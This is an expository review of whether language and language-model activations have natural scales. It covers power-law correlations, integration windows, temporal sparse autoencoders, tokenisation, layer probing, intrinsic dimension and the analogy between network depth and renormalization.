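Lin and Tegmark obtained a power law of this kind in 2017. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) derives one for a model of text in which each level covers twice as many tokens as the level below. It points out that a hierarchy produces a power law only if the strength of each level is, on average, a constant fraction of the strength of the level below.

Measurements on real text do show power-law decay, according to *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024). The amount of training data limits how much context a network can learn to use, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the decay exponent to predict how fast a model improves with more data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found a matching pattern in trained transformers, where the prediction error of a model of fixed size falls roughly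 as a power law in the token's position in the context. Such a curve has no point where further context stops helping. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the text or something more general about the architecture and its training.

Physicists associate power laws with critical points, and *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) looks for a critical point in text generated by the open Pythia models. The generated text goes through a phase transition as the sampling temperature changes, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the text is closest to natural text near the transition. However, text may not need to be at a critical point to have power-law correlations. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*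 (2026) reports them in artificial languages with no apparent critical temperature. It is also uncertain whether a hierarchy can be inferred from a power law, and *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) re-examines that inference.

A power law, whatever its mechanism, is evidence against a single natural length for text as a whole, but particular passages could still have natural lengths. Some sentences end after five words and others after forty, and averaging over many different lengths can produce something like a power law. The sentence could therefore be a natural unit even though no fixed number of tokens is.

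### Swapping words to measure a layer's window

In *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows* (2023), Skrill and Norman-Haignere introduced a way to measure how far back a model's responses reach. They swap one word for another and measure how much the response changes. Doing this at many distances gives an integration window, which is a word's influence as a function of how far back it is. The method needs no gradients or knowledge of the architecture. It also avoids a problem with using attention weights, which show the positions a layer reads from but not the earlier tokens whose information is already in the activations at those positions.

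Across the layers of trained language models, the windows change from exponential to power-law in shape, and from "position-yoked" to "structure-yoked". In a position-yoked window, a word eight tokens back has the same influence whether or not a sentence has ended in between, while in a structure-yoked window its influence can change if one has.

The early layers are thus the best candidates for a natural scale in tokens, because their exponential windows have a definite length. The architecture doesn't require such windows, so they partly answer the objection that full attention would make any analysis by scale impossible. The later layers' windows have no definite length in tokens. An analyst could still describe them in sentences, but averaging over all positions at a fixed distance would blur the boundaries that determine the window.

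Liu and Ding, in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, measured the effect of boundaries from the output instead. They had models predict a word from the full context and again from only a local window, then compared the two sets of probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It averages how far the two distributions lie from their midpoint, so it is 0 for identical predictions and 1 bit for predictions with no overlap. For example, if two candidate words have probabilities of 90% and 10% with the full context but 50% each with the local window, the divergence is 0.15 bits. Liu and Ding found that sentence boundaries strongly affect the integration windows of both humans and language models. The two studies complement each other because a layer may respond to a distant word that doesn't change the prediction.

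### Slow and fast parts of an activation

A layer's activations can also be sorted by how quickly they change along the text. Greenspan and colleagues write that, besides grammar and the meaning of single tokens, a language model has to track things over long stretches, such as the setting, speaker, topic and emotional tone. In 2020, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman treated each neuron's activation along a text as a signal that, like a sound recording, can be split into waves of different frequencies. They kept one band of frequencies at a time and tested which tasks the filtered activations could still support. Low frequencies, which capture slow changes, were good for classifying a document's topic, high frequencies for identifying parts of speech, and those in between for classifying utterances in a dialogue.

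An ordinary sparse autoencoder handles each token separately, so nothing in its training favours features that persist. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective. They divided a dictionary of about 16,000 entries into a "high-level" fifth and a "low-level" remainder. The high-level entries must reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, and then the whole dictionary must reconstruct them. An additional term applies only to the high-level entries:

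−log [exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)]

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between the high-level entries' responses to a token in sample i and their responses to the preceding token in sample j. The term is small when neighbouring tokens from the same text get similar responses and tokens from different texts get different ones. Without the comparison to other texts, entries whose responses never changed would minimize the term.

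Bhalla and colleagues trained these dictionaries on one layer of each of two small language models, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2b. They compared the dictionaries with Matryoshka autoencoders, which have the same nested reconstruction but no temporal term. The two methods reconstructed about equally well, and both accounted for 75% of the variance on Gemma. The table shows three measures of how unevenly the entries respond along a text, also on Gemma. Lower values mean smoother responses.

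| Dictionary | Largest jump between neighbouring tokens | Ratio of fast to slow power, Fourier | Ratio of fast to slow power, wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal, all entries | 0.12 | 0.83 | 8.33 |
| Temporal, high-level | 0.10 | 0.75 | 3.85 |
| Temporal, low-level | 0.15 | 0.91 | 13.96 |
| Matryoshka, all entries | 0.14 | 0.83 | 8.09 |
| Matryoshka, high-level | 0.15 | 0.77 | 7.94 |
| Matryoshka, low-level | 0.12 | 0.89 | 9.17 |

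The temporal dictionary is about as smooth overall as the other one. The extra term seems mainly to separate slow entries from fast ones. How much it improves this separation depends on the measure, since the Fourier ratios are nearly the same for both dictionaries but the wavelet ratios differ widely.

In the more informative test, Bhalla and colleagues fitted probes to the dictionaries' responses to exam questions. The probes predicted a question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal dictionary did clearly better on the first two tasks and lost little or nothing on the third. Its training used none of these labels.

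Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, started from how predictable activations are. A weighted sum of the activations at the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current ones. Some of that is automatic, since 500 random directions would capture about 22% of an unstructured signal with 2,304 components, the number in Gemma-2-2B, but 80% is far more. Their method, temporal feature analysis, splits each activation x into a predictable part and a novel part, which share a dictionary D. It minimises

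‖x − D(z_p + z_n)‖² + λR(z_n)

An attention step over earlier tokens produces the predictable code z_p, with the current token determining the attention weights. A sparse autoencoder applied to the remainder produces the novel code z_n. The sparsity penalty R applies only to z_n.

On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders, with relative errors of 0.14 to 0.15 on stories, web text and code. Lubana and colleagues then split the frequencies in the activations into slow and fast halves with equal energy. They compared each half with the codes using centred kernel alignment, which is high when the same pairs of tokens are similar in both representations.

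| Code | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoders | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

The predictable code also changed with the content of the text. In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. In chat transcripts, the predictable code separated the user's text from the assistant's, even though Lubana and colleagues had trained the method on a model that was not tuned for chat.

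### Is the split found or built in?

Neither method measures how many timescales a layer has, since both have two parts by design. Bhalla and colleagues suggest adding separate levels for sentences, paragraphs and books. In their comparison, Lubana and colleagues set the cut between slow and fast at the frequency that divides the signal's energy in half. Every signal has such a frequency, even one whose spectrum is a featureless power law, so the cut isn't evidence of a natural scale.

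The contents of the slow part also depend on the settings. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token on Pythia with a random earlier one from the context window instead of its immediate neighbour, probe accuracy rose by 11 percentage points for identifying which question a token came from and fell by 10 for identifying its part of speech. Giving half the dictionary to high-level entries raised the first accuracy by 9 points and lowered the second by 8. If the network had a sharp boundary between slow and fast features, the results would probably be less sensitive to these choices.

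The smoothness of the predictable code is also partly built into the method. An average over many earlier tokens changes slowly almost regardless of what the tokens are, so the similarity of 0.75 to the slow half is weaker evidence than it looks. The code's size may also be misleading. On web text, it makes up about 80% of the reconstruction by length but alone explains only 17% of the variance, against 66% for the novel part. A vector shared by every token would also add length while explaining little variance, so some of the slow part may be little more than the average activation. A useful control would be to train the method on shuffled text and measure how much of the split remains.

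The match with events, speakers and exam subjects is harder to explain away, because neither objective contains information about them. There is also some evidence that the model uses the slow features. Bhalla and colleagues strengthened individual entries while Gemma was generating text. Strengthening high-level temporal entries changed the subject and left the text coherent over a wide range of strengths, whereas strengthening Matryoshka entries a lot often made the model repeat tokens. They note that this intervention suits slow features because it raises an entry at every token, which is how a slow feature behaves anyway. So it seems that the network carries slowly changing information, but that the analyst still chooses where to divide slow from fast.

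That line may also fall differently at different depths. Lubana and colleagues worked about halfway through their models. In a layer about 81% of the way through a Llama model, they found that the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that late layers discard context that the next prediction does not need. This need not contradict the long windows that Skrill and Norman-Haignere found in later layers, because the two methods measure different things. A distant word can influence an activation that still changes sharply from one token to the next. The balance between the parts may also partly reflect how the training happened to go. In Llama models, the novel part often came to dominate late in training before Lubana and colleagues changed how the method selects its active entries.

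### Tokenisation as a scale

All of these distances are measured in tokens, and the size of a token is a design choice. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. For example, it might merge "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) treats the number of merges as a scale running from letters to words and beyond.

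They applied this to a collection of film reviews. As the merges accumulated, token frequencies approached Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k. The entropy of the token frequencies, which measures how unpredictable a randomly drawn token is, rose steeply over the first several hundred merges and then ever more slowly. For an exactly Zipfian vocabulary of V tokens, their formula for the entropy reduces to

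S = ln H + (1/H) Σ (ln k)/k

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/V and the sum runs from k = 1 to V. With 10,000 tokens, this gives 6.6 nats, or 9.5 bits. Berman and Stapleton also trained GPT-2 models on the reviews at different numbers of merges. After 100 merges, their prediction was about three times the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and the gap closed as the number of merges grew. Attention between nearby tokens weakened at the same time, which they take as a sign that neighbouring tokens had become less dependent on one another.

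This resembles the thinned Ising chain, except that byte-pair encoding discards nothing, since the original text is recoverable from the merged tokens. Attention could also be weaker simply because more merges make each token rarer, so the models have fewer examples from which to learn how it relates to its neighbours.

No particular number of merges stands out either. The entropy curve bends gradually, and Zipf's law is a power law in rank, so it has no characteristic rank. Berman and Stapleton describe Zipf's law as the large-scale limit that language flows towards. However, as they acknowledge, random strings of equally probable characters also follow a law close to Zipf's, so reaching that limit is little evidence of anything specific to language.

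The conference abstract *Evolution of Language Statistics under Renormalization Group Flow* makes the comparison with renormalization more precise. It treats each merge as a renormalization step, with the count of the most frequent pair as the cutoff, and derives exact rules for how the counts of all neighbouring pairs change. It then obtains a closed equation by assuming that counts of single tokens and neighbouring pairs are enough, which is a strong assumption for text with long-range correlations.

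A correlation length measured in tokens depends on the tokeniser. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, found that tokenisation varies significantly between models and between kinds of text, so token counts are not directly comparable. If one tokeniser averages four characters per token and another averages three, a correlation length of 14.4 tokens under the first is about 58 characters, or about 19 tokens under the second.

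## Do successive layers form levels of abstraction?

Each layer starts from the output of the one before, so successive layers could progress from detail to abstraction. This hypothesis combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that layers differ from each other. The second is that they fall into blocks, with boundaries that analysts using different methods would agree on. The third is that later blocks are more abstract than earlier ones. The first claim alone is weak evidence of levels, because layers differ in almost any computation that runs in stages.

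### Probing one layer at a time

The idea that successive layers form levels of abstraction comes from image recognition. In convolutional networks, early layers seemed to respond to edges, middle layers to textures, and late layers to objects and their parts. Zeiler and Fergus published well-known pictures of these patterns in 2014. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) measured the change instead of judging it by eye, fitting a separate linear probe to each layer to predict the image's class.

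They tested ResNet-50, an image classifier built from 16 blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. On ImageNet, the probe's error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. A layer can't add information about the class that was missing from its input, but it can lower the probe's error by rearranging the information it receives so that a weighted sum can extract it.

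The steady fall in error is evidence that layers differ, but shows little sign that they form blocks. ResNet-50 has three places where the number of channels, or separate feature maps, doubles. The error fell by 1 point at the first, rose by 1 at the second and fell by 10 at the third, the largest change between neighbouring blocks. But the probe averages each channel over the image, so it also has twice as many inputs from there on. Some improvement with depth doesn't require learning. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network had any training.

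In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) applied the idea to BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in masked words. Older language software first labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally matched pronouns to the things they referred to. Tenney and colleagues fitted probes for eight such tasks and summarised the depth of each in two ways.

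- *Centre of gravity.* The probe reads a weighted average of all layers, with weights s_ℓ that it learns. The summary is the average layer, Σ ℓ s_ℓ.
- *Expected layer.* A series of probes reads layers 0 to ℓ, for increasing ℓ. If adding layer ℓ improves the score by Δ_ℓ, the summary is Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, starting from layer 1.

The expected layer and the centre of gravity both put parts of speech first, then parsing, then semantic roles, then pronouns. But they place these tasks at different depths. In the 24-layer BERT, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. If a task gained 8 points at layer 2 and 1 point each at layers 20 and 22 (invented numbers), its expected layer would be 5.8, even though there was no gain near layer 6. Its centre of gravity would probably be much higher, because the largest weights tended to fall at or just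 after the last layers that still helped. In 2022, Niu and colleagues objected that conclusions about a pipeline depend on how one summarises depth.

Part-of-speech tagging may come first in the order partly because it is easy, since probes get 89% of tags right at layer 0, before the network has used any context. For some of the semantic tasks, the weights were close to uniform across all layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but with the information more spread out than the peaks suggested.

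Individual sentences often departed from the order. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", BERT's early layers represented Toronto as a place. Once the probes detected that Toronto was the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation (here, a sports team), so a conclusion at a supposedly higher level had corrected one at a lower level.

To test whether BERT uses the information that probes find, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from one layer at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. When the input was unmasked, a probe could read parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing them did the most damage at layer 11. When the word was masked, removing them did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. For names of people and places, removal and probing both pointed to the last layers. So the pipeline describes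 fairly well when information becomes easy to read on average, but less reliably when BERT uses it.

### Intrinsic dimension

Unlike probes, measurements of intrinsic dimension don't depend on labels that an analyst chose. A layer might have 4,096 activations, but if they vary in only 20 independent ways, the points they form lie on a 20-dimensional surface, which may be curved, and the layer's intrinsic dimension is 20.

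The distances between neighbouring points are enough to estimate it. Take one point, with its nearest neighbour at distance r₁ and its second-nearest at r₂. If points are evenly spread in this small region of a d-dimensional surface, the number within a distance r grows as r^d. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius, so the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds a value m with probability

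P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

The average of ln μ is therefore 1/d, so an analyst can estimate d by averaging ln μ over all the points and inverting the result. The median ratio is 1.41 in 2 dimensions but only 1.04 in 20, because in many dimensions a point's neighbours are almost equally far away.

The estimated dimension can change with the scale of measurement. A sheet of rough paper is three-dimensional under a microscope and two-dimensional on a desk. A generalised version of the estimator compares more distant neighbours, such as the k-th and the 2k-th, so that k sets the resolution. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) chose k for each model and training checkpoint after comparing the results at different scales. A plot of dimension against depth therefore depends on a second scale, which the analyst has to choose, and a peak is more convincing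 if it appears across a wide range of k.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of activations in five language models on three datasets and found a distinct phase of high dimension in the middle of the network. Activations in this phase are the first to contain a full linguistic abstraction of the input, and the first from which other tasks can be learned reasonably well. They can also be used to predict activations from the same phase in other models. Models in which the phase starts earlier predict text better.

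The agreement between different models is the best reason to think that this phase is a property of the networks. Calling it an "abstraction phase" is more debatable, because coarse-graining reduces the number of variables, whereas the number of independent variations is highest here. Some increase is also unavoidable, since a token's activations initially encode little more than the token's identity and can vary with context only once attention has brought the context in. The phase may be where the network has combined the most information about a passage, before it discards whatever the next prediction doesn't need. Its contents would then be more abstract than the words in the linguist's sense, without being a smaller description.

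Skean and colleagues compared layers on many tasks in 2025. They found that intermediate layers often did better than the final ones and that there was an information bottleneck in the middle of the network, according to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025). This bottleneck need not conflict with a peak in dimension, because the amount of information a layer keeps and the number of directions in which its activations vary are different quantities.

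### Deleting and swapping layers

If each layer were a level that depended on the one below, removing a layer or changing the order should ruin the model's output. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this on four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. In one experiment they removed a layer, so that the residual stream passed straight to the next. In the other they swapped two neighbouring layers. They did not retrain the models, and they used a million tokens of text similar to the models' training data.

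The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy when one layer was deleted or two were swapped, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping did less harm than deleting. Deleting or moving the first layer, however, made the model's predictions very uncertain. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had similarly found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer had an almost unnoticeable effect.

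These results count against the idea that each layer is its own level of abstraction. The small transformer that Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained on four-level trees, which handles roughly one level per layer, would presumably not work after such a swap. But the robustness may come more from the residual stream than from anything learned. *Eliciting Latent Predictions* points out that image networks with residual connections tolerate the loss of a layer, unlike those without them. Lad and colleagues suggest that training forms many fairly shallow paths through the network and that their outputs combine like votes, so losing one path matters little.

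From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | joins tokens into words and names, using nearby context | extreme sensitivity to deletion and swapping; attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | builds features of the context | better probe results, with little progress toward a prediction |
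| Prediction ensembling | turns features into candidates for the next token | neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | removes features that are no longer needed | neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens |

The logit lens measures progress toward a prediction by applying the model's final readout to an earlier layer's activations, skipping the remaining layers. Its output stays far from the model's real prediction in the first half of the layers, then starts to approach it rapidly at about the depth where the probability-raising neurons appear. These neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the model. In the last layers, neurons that lower probabilities outnumber them.

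Deleting or swapping layers sets the two ends of the network apart, but doesn't reveal the boundary near the middle. The case for that boundary depends on the logit lens and neuron counts. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are fuzzy, that more than one stage can happen at once, and that their averages over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token. Another analyst could therefore reasonably merge or divide some of the four functions they propose.

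### More levels or smaller steps?

A deeper model could use its extra layers to build on the results of earlier ones and reach more abstract concepts, or it could do the same work as a shallower model in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues investigated which happens, working mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and usually with ten maths word problems.

They first compared the size of each layer's contribution with the size of the residual stream it was added to. The ratio was fairly steady over the first half of the network, then dropped sharply and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected, because the residual stream grows as layers add to it. If all contributions were the same size and pointed in unrelated directions, the ratio at layer ℓ would be about 1/√ℓ, or 22% at layer 20, 16% at layer 40 and 11% at layer 80. This decline is gradual, so the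 sharp drop in the middle of Llama needs another explanation.

The direction of the contributions changed at the same point. In much of the first half, layers tended to cancel part of what was already in the residual stream, while from the middle on they tended to strengthen it.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped a layer and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed, relative to its original size. These contributions changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half and little when it was in the second, although skipping a layer in the second half still affected the prediction of the current token about as much. When they skipped a layer only for tokens up to some point in the text, layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for some layers at the very top. The logit lens prediction again began to approach the final prediction at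 the same depth. The first half seems to build up results for other layers and tokens to use, while the second half seems mostly to refine the prediction for the current token.

Four kinds of measurement therefore place a boundary near the middle of the network. Lad and colleagues found a change about halfway through other models. Together, these results are good evidence for at least one boundary that does not depend on a particular method, though both studies use the logit lens.

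The evidence for successive levels within the first half is weaker. If layers worked like levels, a question that needs more steps of reasoning should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues gave each layer ℓ an importance e_ℓ, based on its effect on later tokens. They then computed the average depth, Σ ℓ e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ, for maths problems of increasing difficulty and for questions that require chaining together a known number of facts, with 20 examples of each kind. The average depth did not rise with the difficulty of the problem or the number of facts.

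Their last test compared two independently trained models of different depth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's. If the larger model's extra layers computed something new, some of its layers should have been hard to predict. Instead, the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. In a 20-layer and a 40-layer model, for example, this would pair layer 10 with layer 20. Both models start with the same tokens and end with predictions of the same text, so their first and last layers are almost guaranteed to match, and the matches in between are more informative. Tenney and colleagues had found a similar pattern in BERT, whose 12-layer and 24-layer versions handled each task at about the same fraction of their depth.

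If this is right, adding layers divides the same computation into smaller steps rather than adding levels of abstraction, and the fraction of the way through the network is a more natural measure of depth than the layer number. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same under-use of depth in Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. It also says the field still needs more robust and better-validated measures of effective depth.

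When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths exercises, the models used later layers for later steps. The effect was stronger in models that reused the same weights in several layers, and in models that had to predict only the answers, not the questions. The different behaviour of large models may therefore come partly from training on ordinary text, most of which is hard to predict no matter how many steps the model takes.

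### A workspace in the middle layers

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported another block of layers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. By analogy with a theory of conscious access in the human brain, they looked for representations that a model can put into words and use in flexible reasoning. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

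Their tool, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in its activations would alter the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J_ℓ. For activations h_ℓ, the lens then gives the word scores

softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where W is the model's own final readout and norm rescales the activations. Each word in the vocabulary thus has a direction in every layer. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing.

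Gurnee and colleagues compared these sets of directions between layers using centred kernel alignment, which here tests whether the same pairs of words are similar in both layers. The layers fell into three blocks, with the middle one running from about 38 to 92 on a depth scale of 0 to 100. Several other statistics changed near the same boundaries. Before the middle block, the lens gave mostly noise. In the middle block, the same word tended to stay at the top from one token to the next, which suggests content that lasts longer than a single token. In the last block, the lens mostly showed the word the model was about to produce.

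All of these statistics come from one lens, so the boundary at layer 38 could just be the depth at which the lens starts to work. Gurnee and colleagues therefore added a test that does not use the lens. They filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A. At each layer, they measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for pure B and pure A. In early layers, its position changed roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38 on, it stayed near one end or the other and switched abruptly between them.

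This makes the start of the middle block one of the better-supported boundaries in a language model, but the test used only country names, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that the transition is more gradual in some models. They sampled 25 layers, which makes the transition look sharper than it is. The part of the activations that the lens can express accounts for at most 10% of their variance, so most of the evidence about this block concerns a small share of what the layers contain. The boundary at 38 also does not match the one that Csordás and colleagues and Lad and colleagues found near 50. Nobody has applied all of these measurements to one model, so it is unclear whether the models or the methods explain the difference.

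One of their examples also seems to conflict with the finding that models use no more depth on harder problems. They asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, "nine" in later ones and "seven" later still, as expected if the model computed the square before the subtraction. In a separate experiment, removing the strongest word directions from these layers reduced accuracy on questions that chain facts together to nearly zero but had little effect on most predictions of ordinary text. Perhaps an average over layers, like the one Csordás and colleagues used, can stay constant even when the steps of a calculation occur in sequence, or the two models may differ.

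### Do later layers mean greater abstraction?

In language models that predict the next token, the most abstract layers seem to be in the middle. One sign of abstraction is a feature that responds to the same concept in different languages. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues looked at how often each feature in Llama 3.2 1B was active in texts in 15 languages in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in early to middle layers, while features specific to one language were concentrated in middle to late layers. They take this as support for the view that such models translate their input into a common form, work on it, and translate the result back.

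Sharing across languages is an imperfect measure of abstraction, because a feature that responds to commas would also count as shared by many languages. Andrylie and colleagues also considered only features active on more than 10% of the tokens in at least one language, which leaves out most features for specific concepts. But the other evidence supports the same conclusion. The last block that Gurnee and colleagues found concerns the next word, and so do the last two stages that Lad and colleagues propose. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that later layers combine context over longer distances, but this doesn't necessarily make them more abstract, since a network can use a whole page of context to choose between "a" and "an".

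The belief that abstraction keeps rising with depth probably comes largely from image classifiers. A classifier outputs a class, which is also the coarsest description of the image that anyone asks for. When Alain and Bengio found that the class became easier to read at each block, they were measuring progress toward the output, which in a classifier looks the same as progress toward abstraction. A language model, however, has to output a particular token in a particular language, so if it forms an abstract description along the way, it has to turn that description back into detail before the last layer.

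## Is depth a form of renormalization?

Renormalization only removes detail, so a language model that turns an abstract description back into particular words can't be renormalizing from its first layer to its last. It could still do so over part of its depth. Physicists have mostly tested the idea that depth is a form of renormalization on much simpler networks, where they can compare the network's computation with renormalization term by term.

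### Boltzmann machines and coarse spins

*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) uses the restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network of binary units. The visible units, v, hold the data, such as black and white pixels. The hidden units, h, connect to the visible ones but not to each other. The weights define an energy E(v, h), and each joint arrangement of units has a probability proportional to exp(−E). Training adjusts the weights so that the distribution of the visible units alone matches that of the data as closely as possible. The values of the hidden units can then serve as data for a second machine, and a stack of such machines forms a deep network.

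On the physics side, Mehta and Schwab used a scheme by Leo Kadanoff for systems that nobody can coarse-grain exactly. It adds a smaller set of coarse spins h to the physical spins v and couples the two sets through an adjustable function T(v, h). If the physical spins have energy H(v), summing over them leaves an energy H′ for the coarse spins alone:

exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(T(v, h) − H(v))

The physicist adjusts T so that the coarse system's free energy matches the original's as closely as possible. Free energy here is minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(−H) over all configurations.

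The mapping consists of one definition:

T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h)

Here H(v) is the energy function that describes the data. Substituting this into Kadanoff's equation cancels H(v) and leaves Σ_v exp(−E(v, h)), which is the weight the machine gives to h. The hidden units therefore have the same energy function as the coarse spins.

| Kadanoff's scheme | Restricted Boltzmann machine |
|---|---|
| physical spins | visible units |
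| coarse spins | hidden units |
| coupling function T(v, h) | H(v) − E(v, h) |
| smallest difference in free energy | smallest mismatch with the data distribution |
| next round of coarse-graining | next machine in the stack |

The renormalization is exact if Σ_h exp(T(v, h)) = 1 for every arrangement v, which Mehta and Schwab call the trace condition. T(v, h) is then the log probability of h given v, and the machine reproduces the data distribution perfectly. In practice the condition rarely holds, and the difference in the fourth row of the table then matters because the two methods approximate in different ways.

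For the Ising chain, Mehta and Schwab built a stack by hand in which each layer drops every second spin. This shows that a network can renormalize, but not that training would make it do so. For a grid of 40 by 40 spins, slightly above the critical temperature, they trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, even though the architecture did not specify which spins were neighbours.

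This is suggestive, but some of the pattern comes from the set-up. Mehta and Schwab added a penalty that pushed weights toward zero, with a strength chosen to prevent every unit from connecting to every other. A unit limited to a few connections will probably connect to spins that are correlated with each other, which on this grid are close together. They also chose the fourfold reduction at each layer, which is the same as in a scheme that replaces 2 by 2 blocks with single spins.

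### The dispute over the mapping

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that a coarse-graining can preserve the free energy without learning the data. In a simple case of their counterexample, one visible spin is equally likely to be up or down, so each state has a weight of 1. Suppose the coupling to a hidden spin makes Σ_h exp(T) equal to 1.5 when the visible spin is up and 0.5 when it is down. The weights become 1.5 and 0.5, which still add up to 2, so the free energy is unchanged, but the visible spin now points up 75% of the time.

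In *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied that they agreed and had never claimed otherwise. The trace condition requires the sum to be 1 for each arrangement separately, whereas preserving the free energy requires only that the sum average to 1. The counterexample therefore violates the trace condition. They attributed part of the misunderstanding to a typo in the 2014 paper, an "if and only if" that should have been a one-way implication.

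In a revised version of their paper, Lin and colleagues answered that the trace condition isn't enough either. Two systems that don't interact at all satisfy it trivially, so either could count as a renormalized version of the other. They also argued that every renormalization scheme starts from a decision about which features matter, usually macroscopic ones such as the average magnetization, whereas training a machine only to reproduce its data doesn't specify which features matter.

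The reply successfully defends the algebra, but the later objection seems right about what the algebra can establish. Anyone can write down T for any Boltzmann machine, including an untrained one or one whose hidden units carry nothing of interest. The mapping translates between the terms of Boltzmann machines and those of renormalization, but it doesn't show whether training finds large-scale variables.

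### Keeping what a region shares with its surroundings

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, tested this on the dimer model, whose large-scale variables are known but not obvious. In this model, rods lie on links of a grid so that each grid point touches exactly one rod. Over long distances, the model behaves like an electric field whose direction depends on how the rods line up. Koch-Janusz and Ringel added pairs of spins to the model. The two spins in each pair nearly always agreed, but they had no connection to the rods or to other pairs. These pairs form a regular pattern but are irrelevant at large scales.

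With few hidden units, a standard restricted Boltzmann machine learned the pairs. This makes sense given its training objective, since the pairs appear in every sample while the arrangement of the rods varies. But using those hidden units for the next round of coarse-graining would discard the whole dimer model and keep the noise. With enough hidden units to cover all the pairs, the machine began to learn arrangements of rods, but mostly ones in which the electric field averages to zero.

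Their alternative changes the network's objective. It divides the system into a small region, a buffer around it and the environment beyond, and chooses coarse variables for the region that have the greatest mutual information with the environment. The buffer excludes the region's correlations with its immediate neighbours. A standard machine gains by modelling two spins that always agree, because they share up to one bit with each other, but they share no information with the environment. The new method gave the pairs weights of zero and recovered the electric fields.

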